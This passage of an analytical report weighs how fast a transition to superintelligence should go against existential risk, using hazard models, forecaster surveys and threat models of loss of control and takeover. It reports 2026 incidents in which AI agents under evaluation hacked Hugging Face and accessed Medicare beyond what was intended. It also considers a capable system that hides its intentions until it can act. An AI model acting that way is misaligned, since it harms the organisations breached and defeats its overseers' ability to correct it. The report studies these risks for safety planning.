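If s were zero and ζ above 1, every extra year would reduce the total risk, so there would be no best duration. When s is above zero, the safest speed is also above zero.

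A steady pace matters as well. Suppose development pauses for five years and then the whole transition happens in two. The world faces the state risk of a seven-year transition and the step risk of a two-year one, for a total of 27.4 percent. That is worse than a two-year transition that starts immediately, unless people use the five-year pause to make the later steps safer.

### Precautions that tighten as development speeds up

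The example keeps precautions fixed, but a society might become more careful as development speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this response can reverse the result. Suppose that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 1.5, as in their simulation, and that halving consumption for safety would cut the hazard to a quarter. If development then went twice as fast with ζ at 2, the hazard rate would quadruple under unchanged precautions, but their planner tightens precautions until it is only about 1.3 times as high. Society gets through the same stretch of technology in half the time, so the risk from it falls by about a third. Under the same assumptions about γ and safety, a brief acceleration reduces risk at any ζ below 5.

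To achieve this, the planner gives up about 43 percent of current consumption for as long as the acceleration lasts. The planner must also already be sacrificing consumption for safety. Until then, the threshold is 1.

Much of the benefit comes from precautions that cover several dangers at once. In the model, if two experiments take place in the same period, society can pay for one set of precautions instead of two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which works equally well however many laboratories are active. It is unreasonable for safety equipment that each laboratory needs for itself, and they say their formula exaggerates the effect.

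Some AI safety work carries over from one model to another. For example, a method for reading a model's internal reasoning might work on a dozen models. But somebody has to test each new model separately, so a company that trains models twice as often needs twice as many tests a year. More importantly, the planner in this economic model sees the added danger and responds to it immediately, while critics of a fast transition expect a delay between the danger and the response.

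### Fixed reaction times and an exponent above 1

In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, Katja Grace and her co-authors compare the problem to stopping a car. Perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to react. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If events move fast enough, their choices stop having much influence on what happens.

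The exponent ζ can be 2 if people need a fixed time to find and correct each fault. Suppose that the number of faults introduced each year is proportional to the speed of development, and that the danger from each fault is proportional to how far technology advances before people correct it. Doubling the speed then doubles both the number of faults per year and the danger from each, so the annual hazard quadruples. If people also learned to correct faults twice as fast, each fault would be no more dangerous than before, so the hazard would only double and ζ would be 1. The value of ζ therefore depends partly on whether correction speeds up along with development.

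Speeding up might add little risk up to a certain pace and much more beyond it. If a company needs three months to discover and fix a serious fault in a model, it can finish the repair before the next release whether it releases a model every year or every six months. With a release every month, it would have built three more models before finishing the repair, perhaps with the help of the faulty one.

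*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent discussion of how fast AI development could become. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, producing better systems that do the research faster still. Years of progress would then take months or less.

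By one estimate, if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. The estimate is based on uncertain historical data about how much extra research effort speeds up progress in three areas of AI. In two of the three, the plausible range includes values at which progress would gradually slow down instead. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also prevent this acceleration.

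If progress were ten times faster than today, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after what is now 20 years' worth of progress. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and they urge governments to start preparing before they know whether an explosion will happen. They expect the mismatch between threats and defences to vary by field. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital and might speed up together. In biology, AI could help people design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but viruses spread by themselves, while people must manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines.

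They also give a reason to think correction could slow down as development speeds up. When people do less of the research themselves, they may lose the expertise and opportunities they need to find faults. In the simple model above, if reaction time lengthened with speed, ζ would rise above 2.

International rivalry could also push the exponent above 1. If technology advances at ten times today's pace, a country with a six-month lead is ahead by what would now be five years of progress. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They think this prospect might tempt a rival to strike first, which could happen without either country making a technical mistake.

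### Several crises at once

A government that can handle one emergency may fail when it faces four at once. Suppose a transition brings ten major problems and each needs six months of a government's full attention. If the problems are spread over 20 years and never overlap, the government is dealing with one about a quarter of the time. If they are spread over two years, it has an average of two and a half to deal with at once.

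*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if a century of technological progress took place in a decade. Its list of challenges includes AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, the concentration of power, the moral status of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and problems that nobody has thought of yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse also emphasise that the progress would bring enormous benefits, including better tools for cooperation and government.

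The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. If it had unfolded ten times faster, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had about 31 hours to make their decisions. They changed their minds during the crisis, and a single message between them could take many hours to arrive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss when most of the problems could be left to a trustworthy superintelligence. They identify some challenges that arise, and some opportunities that disappear, before such a system could help. A very short transition brings this help sooner, but it makes the early challenges harder to handle because they arrive together.

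### How long corrections took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long people currently take to discover what AI systems have done. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published its *Brief independent investigation* on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

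A second incident took much longer to come to light. OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Anthropic had a comparable delay. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

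According to METR measurements cited by Chan and colleagues, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, so the Medicare lag spans nearly one doubling. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, it would span about nine. OpenAI would then have learned about the behaviour of a system it had long since replaced with far more capable ones.

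These incidents don't measure ζ. That would require comparing how often similar faults caused harm at different speeds of development, and the incidents all happened within a few months of one another. They also exclude any incident that nobody has discovered, which probably makes the typical lag look too short. However, the difference between nine days and 84 suggests that the lag isn't fixed. Hugging Face had good reason to watch its own systems, and its announcement preceded OpenAI's finding. Better monitoring could shorten other lags too, but finding the cause is only part of a correction, as the pauses in training after the incidents show.

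People also need time to act on what they learn from an incident. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, that neither research nor policy can change much in response if very little time separates the first serious warnings from the arrival of highly capable systems. The belief that AI would develop gradually has long been a reason to expect enough time. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who held that belief, said in September 2026 that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind is a judgement, and it concerns how soon the danger could arrive more than how long the dangerous period should last.

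### AI that speeds up correction

AI could also shorten reaction times. AI Impacts lists this among the main objections to the argument from speed, and Chan and colleagues accept that AI could accelerate both safety research and the work of governments. They mention a study in which AI helped people find common ground on political questions. If development went ten times as fast, but people could also detect faults, agree on a response and carry it out ten times as fast, the extra speed would not make each fault more dangerous.

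Speeding up only part of the correction process would not be enough to keep pace with faster development. Suppose correcting a fault takes 12 weeks, nine for technical investigation and three for decisions by managers and officials. If AI makes the investigation ten times as fast but the decisions take as long as before, the correction takes about four weeks. If development is also ten times as fast, technology advances more than three times as far in those four weeks as it previously did in 12.

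Officials could delegate the decisions as well, but then they would have to trust the AI systems that make them. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved problem, and OpenAI found its recent models harder to oversee than earlier ones. The systems that people would most like to use to speed up correction may themselves need correcting. This reply is therefore strongest for computer security and for narrow tools whose work people can check, and weaker for deciding whether a company should deploy its next and most capable model.

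AI Impacts also raises the more sceptical objection that deliberate steering may have played only a small part in the survival of civilisations. If so, losing the time to steer would do little harm. The objection is somewhat persuasive for past dangers that people survived through luck or because the technology was less destructive than they feared. It is harder to apply to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, because someone has to find and fix the problem to make them safe.

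### Failures that slow change can hide

More time helps only if people notice that something is going wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an existential catastrophe without any sudden event. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them. Each replacement may be sensible in itself, and each makes the next one easier. Humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system rebelling.

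A slow transition might make this harder to see. If a country's civil service replaced a third of its staff with AI in a month, there would be protests and an inquiry. The same change over ten years might attract little attention, and a generation of officials who had never known anything else might not think of it as a loss. For this kind of danger, going half as fast could double the time people take to react, in which case the change would go just as far before they responded and slowness would have no advantage. If their reaction time more than doubled, slowness would make matters worse.

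But a fast transition also carries the danger of gradual disempowerment. It replaces the same workers and officials over a shorter period, leaving people less time to organise while employers and governments still need them. Chan and colleagues worry that automating important state functions would reduce the human cooperation needed to seize power, which is a problem at any speed. It would help to record how much influence people still have and to require somebody to respond when it falls. These safeguards take time to set up, so the danger counts more against a slow transition without them than against slow transitions in general.

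### A single decisive failure

The argument from reaction times applies only if people survive a mistake long enough to correct it. Some failures might not allow that. If a newly trained superintelligence could take over the world on its first day and intended to, having a year before the next launch would not help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides from January 2025 include the example of building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". The risk from such a launch is much the same whenever it happens, unless people have learned something beforehand that makes it safer.

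This reduces the benefit of slowing down without removing it. Suppose that half of the step risk in the earlier example comes from decisive failures, for which ζ is 1, and half from failures that people can correct, for which ζ is 2. With a state risk of 1 percent a year, total risk is then

X = 0.01T + 0.25 + 0.25/T.

When people cannot correct every failure, the safest duration falls from about seven years to five, and the lowest attainable risk rises from 13.2 percent to 29.5 percent. A two-year transition has a risk of 32.6 percent, about 3 percentage points above that minimum. The gap was more than 10 points when people could correct every failure.

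The weight given to decisive failures should depend on whether smaller ones would come first. People survived the incidents of 2026 and could study them. If more capable systems fail in similar ways before any can cause a catastrophe, the time between one system and the next is valuable for studying those failures. But earlier incidents may teach people little about a decisive failure if a capable system would hide its intentions until it could act on them successfully. In that case, a slower transition helps only through work finished before that system's launch.

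## How much existential risk does waiting carry?

A fast transition would shorten our exposure to state risk, so the case for it depends on how high that risk is. The worked examples so far have assumed 0.1, 1 or 5 percent a year to show how much the answer changes with this figure. Most estimates of the existential risk from everything except AI are below 0.1 percent a year. Existing AI systems may raise the state risk, but nobody has a good measurement of how much.

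Waiting seems harmful largely because of ordinary deaths, which do not threaten humanity's survival and so add nothing to X. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million in a decade, and a superintelligence that cured ageing ten years sooner might save many of them. From a person-affecting view, failing to save them is an enormous loss.

### Natural hazards

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates limits on the yearly risk of extinction from how long humans have already survived. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. At an extinction rate of one in 14,000 a year, it would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, which practically rules that rate out. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. Applying the same one-in-ten test to the two million years of the genus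 *Homo* produces the tightest bound, one in 870,000 a year.

Only a species that survived can do this calculation, so a long record could reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found it small in most cases. If extinction rates were high, the few species that survived to develop science would be those that did so unusually quickly, so their records would be short. In the simplest model, the bias loosens the one-in-14,000 bound by a factor of about 1.2 at most. It becomes severe only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the researchers consider implausible.

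*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites the researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bound on the natural extinction rate ignores how an old threat, such as a volcanic eruption, might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. Even if the true rate were ten times the tightest bound, though, natural hazards would add only about 0.01 percent to the risk of extinction over a decade. The bound does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, because our ancestors never faced them.

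### Nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. The median expert also thought that six policies, including a secure crisis network linking the leaders of nuclear states, would together halve the risk. Some of the risk of waiting could therefore be reduced without superintelligence.

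Ten million people is about one in 800 people alive, so most wars that met this threshold would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite modelling in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, because smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Another team expects much less smoke. Even in the worse case, around three billion people survive, and Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* adds that people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably live through the nuclear winter.

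The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 forecasters spent months debating their predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the superforecasters' median estimates. They gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074 percent chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. On those figures, about one in 50 nuclear wars that killed more than a tenth of humanity would end in extinction. The second forecast omits a war that left millions alive but permanently unable to rebuild, which would also be existential. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) includes that case in its definition, and still puts the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 percent for the coming century.

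The indirect danger may be larger. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that war between great powers could wreck cooperation on AI. At the experts' rate, a ten-year wait carries about a 2.5 percent chance of a war that kills 10 million. If such a war raised the later probability of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points (an illustrative figure), the wait would add about 0.25 percentage points of indirect existential risk. That is about 25 times the superforecasters' estimate for direct extinction over the same decade.

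### Engineered pandemics

Estimates diverge most over engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the superforecasters gave them a 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the tournament's experts on biological risk gave 1 percent. Ord estimated a one in 30 chance that engineered pathogens will cause an existential catastrophe over the coming century, more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

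The two tournament groups disagree mostly about how likely such a pandemic would be to cause extinction. The superforecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic that kills over a tenth of humanity, and the experts gave 3 percent, less than a fourfold difference. But the superforecasters' numbers imply that one such pandemic in 80 would cause extinction, while the experts' imply one in three.

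A pathogen could cause human extinction only if it reached nearly everyone on Earth and killed or sterilised an extremely high proportion of them. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but left survivors. Someone designing a pathogen could aim for a higher toll. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "stealth" scenario in which an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anybody falls ill. They also discuss mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. A group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research aimed at making them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still find extinction more plausible from pathogens combined with other disasters than from pathogens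 alone, and note that Thorstad has criticised Ord's pandemic estimate as too high.

### The background rate as a whole

We can roughly estimate the risk from causes other than AI by subtracting forecasters' estimates for AI from their estimates for all causes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament experts' median for extinction by 2100 as 6 percent and the AI specialists' median for extinction from AI alone as 3 percent, which leaves about 3 percent. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, with AI contributing one in ten, which leaves about one in fifteen.

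| Estimate of risk from causes other than AI | Whole period | Per year | Ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, sum of separate causes | 0.09% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.6% | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Tournament experts, total minus AI | 3% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Ord, total minus AI | 7.4% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Subtracting one median from another is crude, as the first two rows show. The superforecasters' overall estimate of extinction risk is well above the sum of their estimates for individual causes, either because they allowed for unnamed dangers or because people are inconsistent about tiny probabilities.

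None of these numbers rests on much data. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved either the specialists or the superforecasters towards the other side. Ord claims only that his figures are the right order of magnitude. Still, the highest estimate in the table is slightly below the 0.1 percent a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed in their simulation. In the earlier example with a speed exponent of 2, the safest transition would take about 25 years if the state risk were 0.08 percent a year. If AI carries the 10 percent risk that Ord gives it, arriving ten years sooner lowers total risk only if the haste adds less than about 0.7 percentage points to that 10 percent.

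The case for speed is stronger than the average rate suggests. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's figures to separate state risks from step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, total about 0.003 percent a year. Nearly all the rest is step risk from engineered pandemics and other future inventions, at about 8 percent over the century. Superintelligence could help humanity through those later steps if it came first and went well, but if it came last, humanity would have to survive them unaided and then still face the risk from AI.

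Hurrying superintelligence so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies leaves less time to make AI safe. According to the paper, slowing those technologies would achieve the same order without hurrying AI. That requires cooperation that may not exist, but restricting work on mirror bacteria, for example, is probably easier than restricting everything that might be dangerous. The argument for hurrying also depends on when the other technologies would arrive. If a dangerous invention is 50 years away, delaying superintelligence by ten years doesn't expose anybody to it.

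### The risk that existing AI adds

AI systems already in use also add state risk, because they could help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and because they could escape their developers' control.

The best numbers concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Their risk estimates may be no more accurate than their predictions of timing, and someone who uses AI to answer questions about experiments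 still needs the laboratory skills to carry them out.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar estimate from historical cases and expert judgement. If AI enabled another 10 percent of people with science degrees to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The report estimates that this would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Such an epidemic would be terrible, but it would kill roughly one person in 6,000.

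How much existential risk this adds depends on how often such an epidemic would become an existential catastrophe. If one in a thousand did, the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would add about 0.001 percent a year, as much as the superforecasters' estimates for all the separate causes combined. If one in 50 did, it would add 0.024 percent a year, approaching Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. I know of no good evidence for choosing between these fractions.

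Cyber capability is a less direct route to extinction. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, showing that current systems can break into a real company without their developer intending it. To threaten everyone's survival, an attack would have to set off something else, perhaps by disrupting nuclear command systems or cutting off power and food to many cities at once. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins take the fragility of supply chains seriously, but they consider total extinction very hard to bring about, even when several disasters coincide. The July attack is stronger evidence about the danger of losing control of later, more capable agents than about the danger of hacking itself.

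In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, and its AI experts put it at 0.02 percent, or about 0.0025 percent a year. Both forecasts predate every system involved in the incidents of 2026. Even if the experts' forecast was ten times too low, existing AI would still add less state risk each year than Ord assigns to everything else.

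### Halting at a dangerous level

A complete pause in AI progress holds risk at the level it has reached, so the risk of waiting depends on when the pause begins. At the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts, a ten-year pause that begins before AI can substantially help somebody make a pathogen carries a 3 percent chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. If the pause begins just after AI gains that ability, the chance is 14 percent.

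The risk can also rise during a halt. Computer hardware keeps getting cheaper unless somebody restricts its development too, so more groups become able to train models that only the largest companies could once afford. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns of an extreme case in which anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Long before that, if the halt bound only a handful of companies, many others could catch up to the dangerous level of capability. A developer also cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work).

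Safeguards can remove much of this risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if companies kept advanced models private and protected them against users who try to bypass their restrictions, and if firms that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. Over ten years, the risk would fall from 12 percent to 4 percent.

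So a halt at an intermediate level of capability is tolerable if people can reduce the hazard while it lasts. If they can't, it might be safer to return to weaker models or to continue towards better defences. Continuing makes sense only if the next level is safer to stay at and the risk of getting there is smaller than the risk it removes.

### Would superintelligence end these risks?

Getting superintelligence ten years sooner would avoid about 0.8 percentage points of existential risk if it eliminated a background risk of 0.08 percent a year, but only about 0.4 points if it halved that risk.

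According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the hazard would vanish almost by definition if the superintelligence shared human goals. Such a system could detect new pathogens early and design treatments for them, or work out how to deflect asteroids. It could also help with coordination. If a technology ever allowed any individual to destroy the world, preventing its use might require universal surveillance or much better global cooperation than humans have managed so far.

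Settling other planets would also protect humanity, because one disaster would rarely reach people living on many planets under separate governments. But Thorstad objects that this would help mainly against natural hazards. His objection is strong, since Ord estimates the existential risk from those hazards at only one in 10,000 this century, out of a total of one in six. Settlement might also help against some diseases, if travel were slow enough to allow quarantine. Some writers whom Thorstad cites think it would increase risk by giving humanity more to fight over.

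The argument from definitions also leaves out the new technologies a superintelligence would make possible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct threat of extinction. A superintelligence would produce such technologies faster than anything before it. The world would become safer only if defences kept ahead of weapons, and even a very intelligent system cannot guarantee that in a field where attack is easier than defence.

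There might also be several superintelligences controlled by different groups. Two rival governments could each have one that obeys them perfectly and can prevent accidents at home. But if one side found a way to disable the other's nuclear submarines, the other would have a reason to strike before it lost them. A single superintelligence in charge of the whole world would avoid this rivalry, but would make the goals of whoever controlled it very hard to change.

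A follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament gives indirect evidence. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour in general had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, while the AI experts' was 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200. The experts evidently expected most of the risk to come before 2100. The superforecasters expected twice as much risk in the twenty-second century as before it, about 0.02 percent a year, which is higher than their background rate in the table above. This evidence is weak because only 23 experts answered and human-level AI is not superintelligence, but it suggests that people who think hard about forecasting do not assume the annual risk will fall sharply.

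I find the argument that superintelligence would greatly reduce existential risk persuasive if control of it is secure and reasonably unified, and weak otherwise. A fast transition would bring this possible protection sooner but leave less time to arrange who will control superintelligence.

### Does advancing progress bring the end forward?

Toby Ord examines a related problem in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He supposes that a burst of effort puts all progress, moral and institutional as well as technological, a year ahead. If life keeps getting better, people in every later year are better off than they would have been. The usual argument for progress rests only on this gain. But humanity will end some day, and the value of the burst depends on whether it also makes that end come earlier.

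Suppose that humanity has four periods left and that the quality of life in them is 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. Advancing progress by one period skips the first. If the end comes on a fixed date, as it would with an asteroid, humanity gets 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. If the end comes with a certain level of development, as it would if some invention always proved fatal, humanity gets only 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. More generally, with quality of life q(t) and an end that moves forward along with progress, a one-year advance changes the total by

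−∫₀¹ q(t) dt,

which is the value of the first year, lost and never replaced. Ord compares it to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on: the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

Ord leaves open which kind of ending is more likely, and he does not claim that progress is bad. He accepts that it could lengthen humanity's future by providing protection. But he doubts that protection against natural hazards is enough to make the case for progress, because natural extinction risk is so low and progress itself seems to have introduced larger dangers.

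Ord's argument is about how much good the future contains, whereas this report judges safety by the probability of catastrophe. If humanity is certain to reach a fatal invention, advancing progress brings the catastrophe forward without changing its probability. Advancing progress does lower the probability when it lets humanity escape a state risk sooner. His two endings are extremes, and he suggests modelling the cases between them with a hazard that varies over time.

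Speeding up AI alone would be what Ord calls differential progress, which needs a separate justification from speeding up everything together. If advancing everything were harmful but advancing certain parts were beneficial, then advancing only the remaining parts would be worse than advancing everything. Ord suspects that moral and institutional progress would compare favorably with technological progress, which made nuclear weapons possible.

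## How much safer does extra time make the transition?

On Ord's figures, ten more years without superintelligence would add only about 0.8 percentage points of existential risk, so the case for a delay depends on how much safer the launch becomes in that time. Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gives a rule for when to stop waiting based on this trade-off. Using the rule requires knowing how fast safety work lowers the risk of a launch, and hardly anybody has good evidence about that.

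### A rule for when to launch

Binder assumes that humanity can launch a superintelligence whenever it likes. With probability p the launch ends in catastrophe, and otherwise all existential risk ends. Until then, other dangers add state risk at a rate of s a year. If humanity waits t years, its chance of coming through safely is

e^(−st) × (1 − p(t)),

where p(t) is the launch risk after t years of safety work.

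Suppose that p is 20 percent today and falls continuously at 10 percent a year, and that s is 1 percent. Waiting one year lowers the launch risk to 18.1 percent, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing what would have been an 80 percent chance of success, an expected loss of about 0.8 points. The first year of waiting is therefore worthwhile. Each later year brings a smaller gain, because 10 percent of a smaller risk is less, and eventually the gain is smaller than the loss.

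Write r for the rate of safety progress, the yearly proportional fall in p. Waiting gains rp a year and costs s(1 − p) a year. Setting the two equal gives the launch risk at which humanity should stop waiting:

p = s/(r + s).

The risk takes ln(p₀(r + s)/s)/r years to fall from p₀ to s/(r + s). The table keeps p₀ at 20 percent and r at 10 percent a year.

| State risk per year | Best delay | Launch risk by then | Total risk |
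|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 30 years | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | about 8 years | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| 2.5% | none | 20% | 20% |

Nobody in the previous section's surveys put existential risk from other causes anywhere near 2.5 percent a year. That figure is the constant death rate at which a person would live another 40 years on average, as in Bostrom's simplest calculation. Somebody who cares only about being alive after a successful launch should use it in place of s, and so should launch at once. Waiting 30 years would cut humanity's risk from 20 percent to 3.9 percent in the first row, but it would cut that person's own chance from 80 percent to less than half. Counting individual deaths as if they were existential risk therefore changes the answer from a 30-year wait to none. (The world's actual death rate is lower at present, about 0.8 percent a year, because so many people are young. At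 that rate the best delay would be about ten years, though the rate would climb as today's population aged.)

A government that fears losing a war may reason in the same way. It may treat its own defeat as the catastrophe, use an s of 1 percent, and accept a launch risk of 9 percent where humanity as a whole should hold out for 1 percent. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore raise existential risk. Suppose the launch risk is 15 percent, and a treaty three years away would bar anybody from launching until the risk reached 1 percent. Without the technique, the government would wait about five years, so the treaty would bind it before it launched. If the technique cut the launch risk to 8 percent today, the government would launch today. If nothing like the treaty were coming, the technique would help, because the government would otherwise launch at 9 percent.

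Any constant state risk is eventually fatal, so the model also implies that humanity should launch at some point, however dangerous the launch remains, unless people can bring s close to zero by other means.

### How much depends on the rate of progress

How much a delay can achieve depends heavily on r when s is fixed at 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk again starts at 20 percent.

| Rate of safety progress per year | Total risk after a ten-year delay | Best delay | Total risk at the best delay |
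|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20.0% | none | 20.0% |
| 1% | 18.9% | 79 years | 16.0% |
| 5% | 13.0% | 46 years | 6.4% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 14 years | 1.7% |

Delaying by a decade cuts the total risk by nearly 12 percentage points if r is 10 percent, but by only about one point if r is 1 percent. The lowest attainable risk depends on the ratio of s to r, so someone who thinks safety research is slow and other dangers are small can arrive at the same minimum of 16 percent as someone who thinks research is fast and other dangers are large. But the first person would need a delay of 79 years to reach that minimum, and the second would need eight.

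An early comparison, *Differential technological development*, favoured speed. It used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, and found that faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's net exposure to the most extreme risks. That result depended on a simple reading of one group's guesses, made when hardly anyone was working on AI safety.

A constant r also implies diminishing returns. If r is 2 percent a year, cutting the launch risk from 50 percent to 49 takes about a year, while cutting it from 2 percent to 1 takes 35. Research often goes like that, because people solve the easy problems first. But the number of safety researchers may grow, and their work may become more relevant as they see the kind of system that will be launched. If those effects cancelled the diminishing returns, the risk might fall by one point a year until it reached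 zero. When s is 1 percent and the launch risk starts at 50 percent, the best time to launch under a constant r is after about 20 years, at a risk of 33 percent. If the risk instead falls by one point a year, it is best to wait the full 50 years, until the launch risk is gone.

### Work that has to be done in order

One reason safety may need calendar time is that its discoveries may have to come one after another. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), who helped found the field of AI alignment, applies this argument to the whole economy. He grants that growth is normally good for people but thinks AI is different, because the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe AI comes first. He argues that safe AI requires mathematical insights that build on one another, while unsafe AI can be cobbled together from parts that many teams develop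 in parallel, and gains more from raw computing power. Faster economic growth would therefore speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI, so he would prefer unsafe AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let a project contain W researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves and a chain of discoveries that takes D years however many people join. With n researchers it takes

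W/n + D years.

In a hypothetical case, safety research needs 1,000 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people, plus 20 years of work that must be done in sequence. With 50 researchers, it takes 40 years. Capability research needs 40,000 researcher-years of divisible work plus two years of sequential work. With 1,000 researchers, it takes 42 years, so safety is ready first. If both fields had ten times as many researchers, safety would take 22 years and capability would take six. The same proportional increase in researchers would move safety from two years ahead to 16 years behind.

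Readers of the 2013 post raised several objections. One was that a general slowdown would also hold back safety researchers, so it would delay the outcome without changing it. This is right only if a poorer world also slows discoveries that build on one another, rather than the thinking behind them taking the same time regardless of wealth. Another reader noted that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that looks serial, and that whole areas of mathematics have advanced quickly as a result. A third argued that money was scarcer in safety research than in chip-making, so extra wealth would buy more progress there. Readers also suggested that if Charles Babbage had finished his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, people might have started on AI safety generations earlier, with hardware far too weak to be dangerous.

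Yudkowsky did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, and he expected any one person's effect on growth to be tiny. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, one commenter cited the researcher Wei Dai's view that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth leaves time to correct this. Someone replied that the resources people spend on safety matter more than the time available for it, and that extra years do little for a poor and reckless society.

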